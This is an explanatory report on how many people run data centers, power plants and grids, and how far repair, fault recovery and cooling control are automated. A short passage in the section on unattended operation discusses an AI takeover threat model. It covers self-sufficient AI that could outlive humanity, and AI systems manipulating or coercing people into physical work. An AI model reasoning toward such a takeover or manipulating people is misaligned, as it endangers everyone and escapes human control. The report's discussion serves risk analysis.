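# How many people it takes to run data centers and power plants, and how much of the work is automated

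## The work of keeping a data center powered and running

A data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of computers that run around the clock. In data centers, large AI systems run on graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar chips, which do many calculations in parallel and draw a lot of power. The biggest sites, which serve a single cloud or AI company, are called hyperscale. They are generally 500 megawatts (MW) or larger, about half the output of a large nuclear reactor, according to *Large Loads*, a report for the electricity industry (Meier, Wright and colleagues, 2026). Technicians, engineers and guards keep these sites running, as do people at power plants, in grid control rooms and in repair trucks, most of whom work outside the data center.

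### From fuel to chip, and back out as heat

Gas and coal plants burn fuel to turn a generator, and nuclear plants boil water with heat from fission to make steam that turns one. Wind, solar and hydroelectric plants depend on the weather. A transformer at the plant raises the voltage, because high-voltage lines lose less energy over distance. Transmission lines then carry the power to a substation near the data center.

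From there the voltage falls in steps. In the conventional layout that Meier and colleagues describe, one transformer lowers the supply to between 11,000 and 15,000 volts for distribution around the building, and others lower it to about 400 volts. Power supplies in each rack (the tall frame that holds the servers) then convert it to direct current at 54 volts. *Emerging Vertical Power Delivery in AI Data Centers* (2026) explains that a regulator next to the GPU makes the last conversion. The processor runs on 0.8 to 1.2 volts, according to *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on power swings during AI training.

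Most data centers also have two layers of backup power. An uninterruptible power supply (UPS), usually a bank of batteries with control electronics, takes over at once when the grid voltage sags and supplies power until generators start. Meier and colleagues give typical UPS runtimes of one to two minutes at hyperscale sites and 10 to 15 minutes at sites that serve financial firms. AI training centers typically have no UPS for their computers, because a training run that loses power can restart from its last saved copy.

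Nearly all the electricity that goes into a rack comes out as heat. *Cognitive Infrastructure* (2026), a paper on data-center management, gives the example of a rack of 64 GPUs that produces about 47 kilowatts of heat, roughly as much as 30 household space heaters. In many AI halls, liquid carries most of that heat away from the chips, while moving air cools the power supplies, memory and storage. Pumps and heat exchangers then move the heat to chillers and cooling towers, and from there it goes outdoors. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) lists chillers and cooling towers among the standard central equipment. If the cooling fails and no spare system takes over, the computers have to shut down.

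### Four kinds of work

At each stage of the chain, people or machines have to monitor what is happening, decide what to do, operate and repair the equipment, and bring in fuel and parts.

| Stage | Watching and deciding | Operating | Repairing | Supplying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant | Following temperatures, pressures and output | Starting, stopping and adjusting generators | Overhauling turbines, pumps and valves | Fuel, spare parts |
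| Transmission and substations | Tracking voltage, line loading and the balance of supply and demand | Opening and closing breakers | Fixing lines and transformers | Transformers, cable |
| Data-center power | Responding to alarms | Moving the load between grid and backup | Changing batteries and breakers | Generator fuel, batteries |
| Servers and network | Finding failed chips and links | Restarting machines, moving jobs elsewhere | Cleaning connectors, swapping parts | GPUs, drives, cables |
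| Cooling | Checking temperatures, flow and leaks | Running pumps and valves | Sealing leaks, replacing motors | Water, coolant, filters |

Automation has gone much further in some of these columns than in others. For example, according to the *Incident Review* from NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, a surge-protection device failed on a 230,000-volt line in Virginia on July 10, 2024. Automatic attempts to reconnect the line caused six faults in 82 seconds. Relays and breakers cleared each one in 42 to 66 milliseconds, far faster than any person could act. Nearby data centers automatically switched to backup power, and about 1,500 MW of demand dropped off the grid.

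People had to do the rest. Grid operators brought the voltage back to normal by disconnecting capacitor banks, which raise it. About 1,260 MW of the load stayed off the grid for hours. NERC traced most of the loss to a control scheme that counts disturbances. It typically moves the data center to backup power after three in a minute and keeps it there until someone reconnects it by hand. The fault on the line was permanent, so a crew also had to repair it.

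In a larger event on July 22, 2026, about 3,800 MW of data centers in Virginia switched to backup power after a line failure. PJM, the regional grid operator, reported that its control room reduced output from power plants and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes.

Supply work moves much more slowly. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) cites International Energy Agency figures showing that average lead times for power cables and large transformers roughly doubled between 2021 and 2024. A site with good stocks might not be affected for months if deliveries stopped, but it would be affected within hours if nobody could reset a breaker.

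### Shift arithmetic

Keeping one post staffed at all hours for a year takes about five full-time equivalents (FTE), where one FTE is the work of one full-time employee for a year, however many people share it. A year has 8,760 hours. Someone on a 40-hour week has 2,080 paid hours, but holidays, sickness and training might leave about 1,750 for the post itself. Dividing 8,760 by 1,750 gives about five.

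Van Loo (2015), in *Proper Data Center Staffing is Key to Reliable Operations*, describes the same method for the Uptime Institute, a company that certifies data centers. The method is to add up the hours of maintenance and shift presence for each trade, then divide by the hours a person can actually work. Staffing one post around the clock takes 4.47 people in the United States and 6.15 in France, according to *How many people does one 24/7 post need?* by Soon, which sells scheduling software.

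Mission Critical Magazine's *Revealing the Myth of Single Person Continuous Shift Coverage* argues for two people per shift instead of one, because electrical switching and work at height are unsafe to do alone, and because two people following a procedure are less likely to skip a step. At five FTE per post, that makes ten shift workers, the article's minimum for a critical facility of any size. It adds five people for management, coordination and administration. These figures are a trade magazine's advice, not a count of real crews. Van Loo recommends a slightly looser minimum of one to two qualified operators on site at all hours.

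The minimum shift crew therefore stays the same even at a smaller site. Ten shift workers amount to one per megawatt at a 10 MW site and 0.1 per megawatt at a 100 MW site. Other work grows with the amount of equipment, and much of it can wait until daytime. At one extremely large data center described by the Uptime Institute, generalist technicians work 12-hour shifts to cover the site around the clock, while a separate day shift with more engineers handles customer projects.

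Larger nuclear plants also have fewer staff per megawatt. World Nuclear News' *Staffing levels steady at US plants* reports averages of 0.94 staff per megawatt at plants with one reactor and 0.58 at plants with two. If each reactor were 1,000 MW, a plant with one would have 940 staff and a plant with two would have 1,160.

Minimum staffing depends partly on rules and judgments about risk. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets minimum control-room crews, but it acknowledges that these are based on how large conventional reactors operate and could be too high or too low for other designs. Remote operation can also reduce the staff needed per site, but not to zero as long as someone has to fill the remote post. If a remote control-room post that takes five full-time equivalents (FTEs) to staff covers 20 sites, each site's share is a quarter of an FTE.

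### Staff per megawatt

Staff per megawatt is the number of operating workers divided by capacity. It is useful for comparing sites, but it means little unless the reader knows which workers and megawatts were counted.

Industry representatives told JLARC, the research and audit commission of Virginia's legislature, that a typical data center of 250,000 square feet may have about 50 full-time workers, around half of them contractors. Virginia's roughly 340 data-center buildings need 5,000 MW in total, or about 15 MW each, according to *Comprehensive JLARC Study on Data Centers Highlights Positive Impacts to Virginia Economy*, a summary from VACo, the state's association of counties. That works out to about 3.4 workers per megawatt, or 1.7 without contractors. Both ratios are rough, since a typical building of that floor area may well draw more power than the average one.

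Counting guards, cleaners and staff in remote offices can change the ratio just as much. Ascierto, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *The people challenge*, a staffing forecast from the Uptime Institute, count all of a data center's specialist roles, including contractors, security staff, cleaners and some corporate-level jobs, as well as the people who design and build the sites. A company that counted only the operators on its own payroll would report far fewer people for the same building.

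The number of staff per megawatt also depends on which megawatts are counted. A data center's computing load is the power its computers draw, while its total load also includes cooling, lighting and electrical losses. The usual measure of the gap is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the facility's total energy divided by the energy that reaches the computing equipment. Meier and colleagues cite an industry average of about 1.56 and a Google average of 1.09. A site with 50 staff and 100 MW of computing load would have 0.50 staff per megawatt of computing load. Per megawatt of total load, it would have 0.46 at Google's average PUE and 0.32 at the industry average.

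Rated capacity and actual use can differ by more than that. Ascierto and colleagues assumed that most data centers were designed for 20 kilowatts per rack but ran at 6 to 8, so staff per megawatt in use would be about three times staff per megawatt of design capacity. The same problem arises with power plants. VACo notes that intermittent sources such as solar produce only about 23 percent of their full capacity in Virginia, so staff per megawatt of average output is more than four times staff per megawatt of rated capacity.

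### A ladder of unattended operation

"Running without people" can mean several things, and they differ enormously in difficulty.

The easiest case is an unattended hall, a server room that people normally do not enter, though staff are on site. The obstacle is repair, because either machines must fix the hardware or the owner must leave broken equipment in place and accept the lost capacity. If something unexpected happens, a technician can still walk in within minutes.

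An unattended site normally has no one present; staff run it remotely and visit for repairs, so the equipment has to keep working until someone can get there. Ascierto and colleagues assumed that most data centers under 5,000 square feet already work this way. Van Loo was wary of running critical facilities unattended, arguing that an automated building may correct a single fault but that single faults often cascade. Of the failures that sites avoided in the Uptime Institute's incident records at the time, redundant equipment prevented 38 percent, and good maintenance or on-site technicians who caught a problem early prevented 42 percent. Those records are more than a decade old and provide little evidence about current control software, but they show how much routine human attention contributed.

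An unattended chain is computing, generation and grid all running for a stated time with no human work anywhere. This is much harder than running an unattended site, which can rely on remote operators, line crews and fuel deliveries. Every link also has to keep working the whole time. If ten links each had a 95 percent chance of lasting a month, and failed independently, the whole chain would last the month only about 60 percent of the time. The stated time matters because a chain that runs alone for an hour may have no chance of running alone for a year.

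The top level is self-sufficient AI, a term from Ajeya Cotra, who works on AI takeover risk. In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, Cotra defined it as a set of AI systems, with the physical infrastructure behind them, that could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Cotra thinks it will more likely than not exist within ten years. An unattended chain can run until it uses up its stocks of fuel and spare parts. Self-sufficient AI would have to replace everything that wears out, including the chips and the robots, so it would have to run mines, chip factories and construction sites as well as power plants.

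People concerned with AI risk ask about this because AI systems that killed everyone while still dependent on human workers would soon lose electricity. When such a takeover could succeed therefore depends partly on how much of the work is automated. But Cotra also thinks AI systems could manipulate or coerce people into doing the physical work, or take control while still relying on them, so dependence doesn't guarantee safety.

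### Levels of repair automation

*Self-maintaining [networked] systems* (Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues, 2024), a Microsoft Research paper, adapts the car industry's levels of automated driving into a finer scale for repairs inside a data center. Most of the examples below involve optical transceivers, the plug-in modules that connect network equipment to fiber-optic cables. Dirt or a poor contact in one can interrupt a link.

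| Level | Meaning | Example task |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No automation | Technicians do everything by hand | A technician unplugs a faulty transceiver, waits a few seconds and plugs it back in |
| 1: Operator assistance | Technicians use automated devices | A technician puts a transceiver and its cable into a machine that inspects and cleans them |
| 2: Partial automation | Machines do specialized tasks under supervision or remote control | A robot arm unplugs and reinserts a transceiver while a person supervises |
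| 3: High automation | Machines do whole tasks with limited supervision | One robot removes a transceiver, passes it to a cleaning robot and puts it back, calling a person only if the cleaning fails |
| 4: Full automation | Machines do every repair without supervision | Robots lay a new fiber cable above the racks, as well as doing every other repair |

In 2024 Hong and colleagues wrote that physical repair was still mostly manual in most data centers. A repair usually took days, or hours if it was urgent. The team was working on robots between Levels 2 and 3, and had left laying new cable for later. Level 4 corresponds to the unattended hall, because people could still oversee the work from elsewhere on the site. The levels cover only the data center's own equipment, so a Level 4 site would still depend on fuel deliveries, grid operators and line crews.

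## How many people work at large data centers

Large hyperscale data centers often employ a few dozen to a few hundred people once they are running, according to the Newsweek article *How many jobs do data centers create?* (Skinner, 2026). Construction takes thousands of workers, and the permanent staff can be less than a tenth of that number. Published figures vary widely, partly because some include only a company's own employees, some also include contractors, and some are forecasts made before the site opened.

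### The jobs and the shifts

Hardware technicians repair the computers. Monitoring software usually opens a ticket that names the faulty machine and the likely part. The technician finds the rack, swaps the drive, memory module or GPU board, and checks that the machine works again. Network staff do similar work on switches and fiber-optic cables. Electrical and mechanical engineers look after the switchgear, batteries, generators, pumps and chillers. They inspect this equipment, shut parts of it down for maintenance and respond to alarms.

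Guards control who gets in, and logistics staff receive new servers, keep track of spares and ship out old machines. The manufacturers of the generators, chillers and servers send engineers for major servicing and difficult faults. Microsoft's fact sheet on its Texas data centers (2025) also lists campus managers, trainers and building-maintenance staff.

The people who work at a data center often have different employers. According to JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a typical building has about 50 workers, half of them contractors. The direct employees include facility managers, engineers, data technicians and maintenance staff. The contractors include electricians, pipefitters and guards, who also work at the site full time. At a colocation data center, where a landlord rents space to several customers, the tenants have their own staff to maintain their machines.

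Microsoft also says a typical building has around 50 employees, who work staggered shifts around the clock. Shifts of 8 to 10 hours are the most common, according to Uptime Institute's *Staffing crisis persists as colos struggle to retain junior operators* (2025), an industry survey report. A shift normally starts with a handover of open faults and planned work, and staff spend the rest of it on inspection rounds, repair tickets and scheduled maintenance.

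Fewer than 50 people are in the building at any one time. Staffing one post around the clock takes about five full-time workers, so 50 workers could fill at most ten such posts. If half of them worked only weekday daytime hours, about five people would be there at night and up to 30 on a weekday morning.

### Virginia's 50 workers per building

JLARC's 50 workers for a 250,000-square-foot building come to about 2.5 per megawatt, since a building that size would draw about 20 MW at Virginia's average power use per square foot. Dividing the 50 workers by the 15 MW that an average Virginia building draws gives 3.4 per megawatt, which is too high because the average building has only about 185,000 square feet.

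JLARC's own statewide estimate is lower still, at over 8,000 full-time jobs in fiscal year 2023, counting both direct employees and contract workers. That is about 1.6 jobs per megawatt across the state's 5,050 MW. If each of the 340 buildings had 50 workers, the total would be 17,000.

Several industry representatives gave the figure of 50 for a typical building of a certain size. JLARC's staff also had employment data from companies that use the state's data-center tax exemption, which about 90 percent of the industry uses. The statewide estimate is therefore probably the better guide, though it may be somewhat low for the capacity because the 5,050 MW is a forecast of peak demand in 2024, a year after the job count. More than a quarter of the state's data-center floor space also dates from 2022 and 2023, so some of those buildings may not have been fully staffed when the jobs were counted.

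Data centers need few people for their size. A 250,000-square-foot data center with 50 workers has one worker per 5,000 square feet, while some distribution centers have one per 650.

JLARC's job totals are easy to misread. GMU CARE's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2026), a policy brief from George Mason University, lists about 15,000 permanent operations jobs in the state. That total comes from an economic model that JLARC commissioned, and it includes jobs at suppliers and at businesses where data-center workers spend their wages, such as restaurants. Only 4,400 were direct jobs at data centers, and that figure excludes contractors.

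### What official statistics count

Oregon has a more direct count. Wirkkala and Ferreira (2026), in *Understanding Oregon’s Data Center Industry*, used state employment records to estimate that data centers had 2,630 on-site operating employees in 2024. They excluded contractors, construction workers and corporate staff, and checked the result against other methods. OPB's *Oregon data centers by the numbers* (2026) reports the same number from the final version of the study.

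Oregon's 111 data centers used an estimated 14.0 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of about 1,600 MW. They had about 1.6 employees per megawatt, the same as Virginia's. The match is partly a coincidence because Virginia's ratio, unlike Oregon's, includes contractors and uses peak rather than average demand. If only its 4,400 direct employees were counted, Virginia would have about 0.9 per megawatt.

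Broader categories give much larger totals. Axios' *Data center employment booming in Oregon* (2025) cites Census Bureau data showing more than 8,000 data-center jobs in the state in 2024, three times the on-site count. A presentation on the Oregon Legislature's website cites an estimate by the consulting firm PwC of 9,310 direct jobs in 2023. Part of the gap comes from how official statistics classify companies. Wirkkala and Ferreira point out that businesses in the data-processing category don't necessarily own or operate a data center.

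The gap is even wider nationally. Axios' *Texas is a data center job hotspot in the tech boom* (2025) reports 47,856 jobs in Texas, or 10 percent of the US total, again from Census Bureau data. That implies roughly 480,000 jobs nationwide, but the category also covers web hosting and a few related fields.

Food & Water Watch, a campaign group, estimates that as few as 23,000 people in the US held permanent data-center jobs in 2024. The group assumed that Virginia had about a third of US capacity and that the rest of the country had the same number of jobs per megawatt. Scaling up JLARC's 8,000 Virginia jobs the same way gives about 24,000. The real number of on-site workers is probably higher, because small corporate data centers need more staff per megawatt than Virginia's large ones, but it is likely much closer to 24,000 than to 480,000.

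One projection is far higher than all of these counts. *Not all data centers are created equal*, by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, suggests that over 700 US data centers under construction might bring between 700,000 and 2.5 million new on-site jobs, an average of about 1,000 to 3,500 per data center. Even the large campuses below have only a few hundred workers each.

### Promises and payrolls

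Companies announce job numbers long before they hire anyone, and their agreements with governments may require far fewer jobs. CyrusOne projects 100 jobs at a data center in Illinois, but *The most well-staffed data center in Illinois?* (Raju, 2026) reports that a state document sets a minimum of 25 full-time jobs.

The 57 jobs promised at Abilene, Texas, the flagship campus of OpenAI's Stargate project, are also a guaranteed minimum, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025). The State of Oregon's *Data Centers Overview* (2026), a slide presentation, lists 300 jobs at Abilene during operation and 6,000 during construction. A guaranteed minimum is usually lower than actual employment, because a company has good reason to promise only what it is sure to deliver. Publicity figures are more likely to be too high.

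Microsoft employed 325 people across its Texas data centers, according to a report it published in April 2024, and expected to have 791 full-time employees and contractors there by the end of 2026, as Advisor Perspectives reported. By 2025 the number had reached about 530, according to Microsoft's fact sheet, which is a little under half of the expected increase. The forecast includes contractors but the other two figures may not, so the company may be closer to its forecast than it appears.

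Other large sites also report several hundred people:

- Meta's campus in Sarpy County, Nebraska, has created more than 300 operations jobs, according to Bahar and Wright, in *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets*.
- Two hyperscale data centers in Prineville, Oregon, have provided 600 permanent positions between them, according to Cascade Business News' *Data Centers & Central Oregon*.
- Microsoft had hired around 375 people for full-time positions in Wisconsin by May 2026, while it was starting up its new AI data center there. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Microsoft Says 375 Workers Hired for Mount Pleasant Data Center* (2026) reports that this could grow to 800 by the time the company finishes a second one.

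These headcounts are useful for scale, but they say nothing about staff per megawatt without the capacity that was running at the same time.

### Who is missing from the count

Contractors are the largest group that employee counts leave out. Centeris, a data-center company in Washington State, has 21 full-time employees, but its outside vendors use another 50 to 100 people, according to the Washington State Department of Revenue (2025). Employees are therefore a minority of the company's workers, though some of the vendors' people may work there only part of the time.

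Remote staff are harder to count, because an engineer who watches alarms for ten sites from an office in another state may not appear in any site's headcount.

Construction and refitting also make it hard to separate operations jobs from construction jobs. JLARC notes that a data center has hundreds of electrical and mechanical components that wear out and need replacing. Companies typically replace the computers every five years, and they may have to change the power and cooling systems to suit the new machines. A campus can take five years or more to build out, so construction crews may work next to halls that are already running. Wirkkala and Ferreira estimate that recent data center construction in Oregon has directly supported about 3,900 jobs a year, compared with 2,630 in operations.

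Much of this labor has less effect on how long a data center could run without people. Replacing a working server with a faster one is optional, at least for a while, but a person or machine has to replace a failed pump. Counting everyone on the campus would therefore overstate the work needed to keep existing computers running, while counting only operating employees would understate it, because contract electricians and pipefitters do some of the essential repairs.

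### Staff per megawatt at AI campuses

Abilene is planned to be far larger than a typical Virginia data center. The State of Oregon presentation lists its power as 1.2 gigawatts (GW), so 300 operating jobs would be 0.25 jobs per megawatt. Both numbers are for the finished campus. According to CoStar, the second phase adds six buildings, bringing the total to 1.2 GW, and is expected to be complete by the end of 2026. The 57 guaranteed jobs are a legal minimum and may cover only part of the campus, so dividing them by 1.2 GW would give a misleadingly low ratio, about a fifth as large.

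| Place | Workers counted | Capacity used | Workers per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | Over 8,000 employees and full-time contractors, fiscal year 2023 | 5,050 MW, forecast peak for 2024 | 1.6 |
| Virginia | 4,400 direct employees, average for fiscal years 2021 to 2023 | 5,050 MW, forecast peak for 2024 | 0.9 |
| Oregon | 2,630 on-site employees, 2024 | About 1,600 MW, average use in 2025 | 1.6 |
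| Abilene | 300 expected operating jobs | 1,200 MW, planned | 0.25 |

Abilene would have fewer workers per megawatt than Virginia's data centers, mostly because it would use more power per square foot. Virginia's data centers draw about 80 watts per square foot of building. Abilene would draw about 400, five times as much, because its 1,200 MW would go into 3 million square feet. The number of workers per square foot differs much less. Virginia has about one worker for every 7,900 square feet, and Abilene would have one for every 10,000, or about a fifth fewer for the same floor area.

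A low number of staff per megawatt is therefore weak evidence of automation. The ratio falls when racks draw more power, even if nobody's job changes. For example, a guard can patrol the same building whether each rack draws 10 kilowatts or 100. The presentation's count of 300 jobs may also leave out contractors. If contractors made up half the workforce, as they do in JLARC's typical building, Abilene would have about 600 people, or 0.5 per megawatt.

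Density will probably keep rising. The same presentation forecasts racks of 600 kilowatts in 2027 and close to a megawatt by 2030. But staffing may not keep falling in proportion, because hardware repairs depend more on the number of chips, cables and cooling connections than on floor area. That number grows with the computing load, so hardware repair should make up a larger share of the work at very high densities.

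The evidence on campus size is weaker. A bigger site can spread its minimum shift crew over more megawatts, but the kind of business also affects the count. Wirkkala and Ferreira project that a future hyperscale site in Oregon would average 50 MW and support 209 operations-related jobs statewide. A wholesale site, which leases large blocks of space to major tenants, would average 30 MW and support 46 such jobs. About a quarter of the jobs that Oregon's data-center operations now support are direct. If that share held for both types, the hyperscale site would have about 1.1 direct employees per megawatt and the smaller wholesale site about 0.4.

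Existing sites in Oregon show a similar pattern. *Understanding Oregon's Data Center Industry* (Wirkkala, Walker and Ferreira, 2026), the final report of the same study, places all 67 of the state's operating hyperscale facilities in eastern Oregon. That region has one on-site employee per 7,100 square feet, compared with one per 14,900 in the west, which has a greater mix of facilities. Revelio Labs, however, found that colocation operators employ far more people per square foot than hyperscalers. The two analyses may count different people. Employment records for a leased building could omit tenants' technicians, while an operator's total workforce could include sales and office staff.

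A 1,000 MW campus would have 250 workers at Abilene's planned ratio and about 1,600 at Virginia's. A new AI campus seems most likely to have several hundred, including contractors, because Virginia's ratio comes mostly from less dense buildings. This estimate is based on plans and older sites, not payroll counts.

### Shortages and turnover

Many operators struggle to hire even these relatively small crews. *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) reports on an Uptime Institute survey of 801 data-center owners and operators in April and May 2026. Of the 607 who answered the question on staffing, 53 percent had difficulty finding qualified candidates, up from 46 percent a year earlier. A third had trouble keeping staff. Twenty-eight percent had lost people to competitors, and 10 percent had lost people to employers outside the industry.

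These percentages are shares of respondents, not vacancy rates. A bank with one small data center can count as much as a company with dozens of large ones. About half the respondents are in North America and Europe, and nearly a quarter work for companies that provide data-center or computing services to others. About three-quarters reported no racks of 30 kilowatts or more, so the results describe conventional data centers better than AI campuses.

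The most common skills gaps were in electrical work and among junior and mid-level operations staff, each reported by 38 percent of respondents. Operations management followed at 35 percent and mechanical work at 34 percent. Electrical gaps have grown the most, by 13 percentage points since 2023. Donnellan and colleagues link this to the amount of electrical equipment that very large new data centers need, when many regions are already short of electricians. They also say that large AI facilities make hiring harder because they need more staff for major new projects and new skills for handling hotter, denser racks.

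The Uptime Institute's separate staffing survey, from July to September 2025, drew 864 respondents worldwide, including operators, consultants, design engineers and equipment suppliers. Some questions went only to part of the sample. Turnover was highest among junior and mid-level operations staff, especially at colocation companies. But about three-quarters of the people who left enterprise data centers, which companies run for their own use, had worked there for at least three years, so those sites are losing people who know the equipment well. Donnellan and colleagues report that experienced senior staff are also retiring.

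Data center operators have faced staff shortages for more than a decade, which gives them a reason to automate. But many have responded by spending more on salaries to keep their staff and recruit trained people from competitors. This suggests that much of the work has not yet been easy to automate.

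## Software that runs cooling, power and fault recovery

Software and electrical controls handle the first minutes of most data-center failures. Most of this is ordinary industrial automation with fixed rules, such as starting a spare pump when the pressure drops, and it is much older than today's AI. People usually come in later to find the cause and repair the hardware.

### From alarm to repair ticket

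When a power feed fails, the UPS carries the load while controls start the generators, and a transfer switch moves the building onto them once their output is steady. Many sites also have two separate electrical paths, and each server has a power supply connected to each path. If one path fails, the server draws all its power from the other. In their 2026 survey, Donnellan and colleagues found that 44 percent of operators usually duplicate their power equipment completely, while 40 percent usually have one more unit than they need. A person still has to refuel the generators, repair the fault and, at some sites, reconnect the building to the grid by hand.

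If a chiller fails, sensors detect warmer water or a drop in flow. The building management system (BMS), which controls the pumps, fans and valves, then starts a standby chiller. If the hall keeps heating up, the servers slow their processors and eventually switch themselves off. The site has no spare chiller again until a technician works out why the first one stopped and repairs it.

Servers fail more often than chillers, and recovery is more routine. Each machine regularly sends a short signal called a heartbeat. When the signal stops, management software stops sending the machine work and restarts its jobs elsewhere. It may then reboot and test the machine, returning it to service if it passes and opening a repair ticket if it fails. Recovery is harder for AI training because one job can run on thousands of GPUs at once. The software usually has to stop the whole job, bring in a spare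 machine and resume from the last saved copy.

In all three cases, software keeps the service running by using up a spare, and a person has to restore the spare. A site with no technicians could handle its first failure as well as a staffed site, but might not keep running after the third or fourth failure in the same system.

*Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures* (Meza, 2018), a doctoral thesis based on Facebook's records, describes an incident from October 2013 in which a faulty module in a network switch interrupted traffic. The traffic quickly moved to other switches, but the sudden load overwhelmed some servers, and 2.4 percent of requests failed. Service returned to normal after five minutes. A technician replaced the module and closed the incident the next morning.

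### Repair software at Facebook

By 2018 Facebook had software that automatically repaired network switches. It looked for missed heartbeats and incorrect settings, then tried restarting a connection, restarting the whole switch, or erasing and restoring its storage. If these repairs failed, it opened a ticket for a person.

Meza reports that in April 2018 the software fixed 99.7 percent of failures in rack switches, which connect the servers in a rack to the rest of the network, and 99.5 percent in the fabric switches one level up. It fixed only 75 percent of failures in core devices, which link data centers to each other, and passed the rest to technicians. Many core devices ran their manufacturers' own software, which was incompatible with Facebook's repair tools. Repairs took between 3 and 30 seconds on average. Rack switch repairs waited about a day to start because they had low priority,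 while core device repairs waited four minutes.

The 99.7 percent figure probably overstates how much the software could do alone. Half of all its repairs were turning a port off and on again. Another 32 percent restarted a service that backs up configuration files, whose failure users might never have noticed. Fan failures made up 4.5 percent and switches that had stopped responding made up 4 percent. In both cases, the software collected details and called in a technician. If those cases count as automated repairs, at least 8.5 percent of the repairs still needed a person.

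The results also depended on the equipment. In Facebook's older network, someone had to switch an unresponsive device off and on by hand. The company avoided this by building its own simpler switches, which software could manage. That approach is harder with chillers and generators, where a restart won't fix a leak or a worn bearing.

### AI agents that investigate faults

Conventional repair software tries known fixes from a list. If none of them works, AI agents could in principle take over by reading logs, comparing recent changes and proposing a cause.

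In related work at Meta, AI agents cut the time needed to investigate a performance regression from about 10 hours to 30 minutes, according to *How Meta Uses AI Agents to Supercharge Data Center Efficiency at Scale*, a repost of a company engineering article. A regression here is a change that makes software use more computing power. The wider program has recovered hundreds of megawatts.

This evidence is about diagnosing regressions, not handling outages. During a regression the service is still running, so a wrong answer mostly wastes time and electricity. During an outage, an agent might have to act on incomplete data while the situation gets worse, and a wrong action could spread the failure. Donnellan and colleagues say that few organizations have experience with AI designed for data centers, and that those that do are slow to share results for fear of losing a competitive advantage.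 The largest companies may therefore have made more progress than they have published.

### How learned cooling control works

A conventional building management system (BMS) keeps temperature, humidity and airflow close to target values called setpoints, which it usually calculates with simple formulas. Learned control replaces some of those formulas with a model trained on data, but the BMS still runs the fans and valves.

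*Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes Meta's system, which controls only how much air the supply fans push into the server hall. Its inputs include outdoor conditions, temperatures on both sides of the servers and the power the servers are drawing. Meta trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and learns which ones score best. The best-scoring actions used little energy and water while keeping the hall within its temperature and pressure limits. Trial and error in a live hall could overheat the servers, so Meta trained the system in a physics simulator that started from real past conditions.

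In a pilot that began in 2021, the model directly set the airflow in one of Meta's data-center regions. Fan energy fell by an average of 20 percent and water use by 4 percent, and temperatures stayed within limits.

In 2016, Google used neural networks to recommend settings that would reduce total energy use, and staff decided whether to apply them. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour to check that a recommendation would not break operating limits. Google (2016) reported 40 percent less cooling energy in a live test. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that later researchers criticized this figure as neither peer reviewed nor reproducible. The same paper cites a better-documented result at Google, a 17.9 percent cut in cooling costs from model predictive control, which plans a short way ahead under fixed limits, carries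 out the first step and then plans again.

Google's operators found that applying the recommendations took too much effort, so the company let the software act directly. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe a cycle that repeated every five minutes:

1. The system collected readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use.
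3. The system discarded actions that it was unsure about or that broke safety limits, and chose the most efficient of the rest.
4. The data center's own control system checked the chosen actions against a second set of limits before carrying them out.

If Google's cooling AI broke a safety limit, control automatically moved to a neutral state, with conventional rules as a backup. Operators could also take over at any time. Energy use per unit of cooling was 12 percent below its historical level when the system launched and about 30 percent below it nine months later. Google gave up some savings for safety by keeping the system within a narrow operating range.

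Direct control mostly saved labor that the recommendations had created, because the conventional controls had already been adjusting the cooling without anyone approving each step.

### Cooling control in 2025 and 2026

Meta has since extended its system to its air-cooled data centers, according to Meta's *Closed Loop Cooling Explained* (2026), but the savings the article cites are still those of the original pilot. Most of Meta's newest AI data centers instead use closed-loop liquid cooling, which recirculates the same coolant past the chips. Meta said in 2024 that it planned to apply the same method to its AI designs, but the 2026 article describes learned control only in air-cooled buildings.

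Results from other sites vary a lot. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan et al., 2025), a learned system controlled air-cooling units in a large working data center. It saved 14 to 21 percent of cooling energy over 2,000 hours of experiments and never broke a safety limit. That is encouraging, but 2,000 hours is about 12 weeks, too short to learn much about faults that happen once every few years. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) cites savings of only 3 to 5.5 percent at a tropical site and describes the use of such methods in production-scale data centers as still at an early stage.

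Learned controllers are less well tested on liquid cooling. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) observes that researchers have often validated them at air-cooled facilities rather than at liquid-cooled supercomputers. *LC-Opt* (2025), which provides a simulator for liquid cooling, proposes introducing controllers in stages. A controller would train in simulation, then run on test hardware, then run in "shadow mode" at a real site, where software would log its decisions and compare them with the existing system's without carrying them out. The controller would start to control the site's equipment only after these stages.

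According to Telecompaper, NTT Data and Daikin planned to begin a trial in July 2026 of a system that predicts server temperatures and adjusts the cooling. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that published savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another operator would save.

The possible gain also shrinks as buildings become more efficient. At Google's average PUE of 1.09, overhead uses 9 percent as much energy as the computing equipment. Even if all of that energy went to cooling, a 30 percent cut would save about 2.5 percent of the building's total energy. At the 2026 survey average of 1.52, the same cut would save at most 10 percent.

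Machine-learning control of cooling matters less for running a site without people than its publicity suggests. It saves electricity, and if it fails, the site can return to conventional control rules and run slightly less efficiently. An unattended site could therefore run without it, as long as the pumps work.

### What operators would let AI do

Most operators would let AI analyze their equipment but not control it. Donnellan and colleagues asked 613 operators in 2026 which operational decisions they would allow AI to make if it were adequately trained on historical data. The table compares their answers with those in Uptime Institute's 2025 survey.

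| Use of AI | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Analyzing sensor data and prioritizing alarms | 73% | 71% |
| Predicting maintenance needs | 70% | 65% |
| Writing operating procedures | 55% | 55% |
| Controlling equipment, such as cooling setpoints | 35% | 31% |
| Arranging staff shifts | 21% | 24% |
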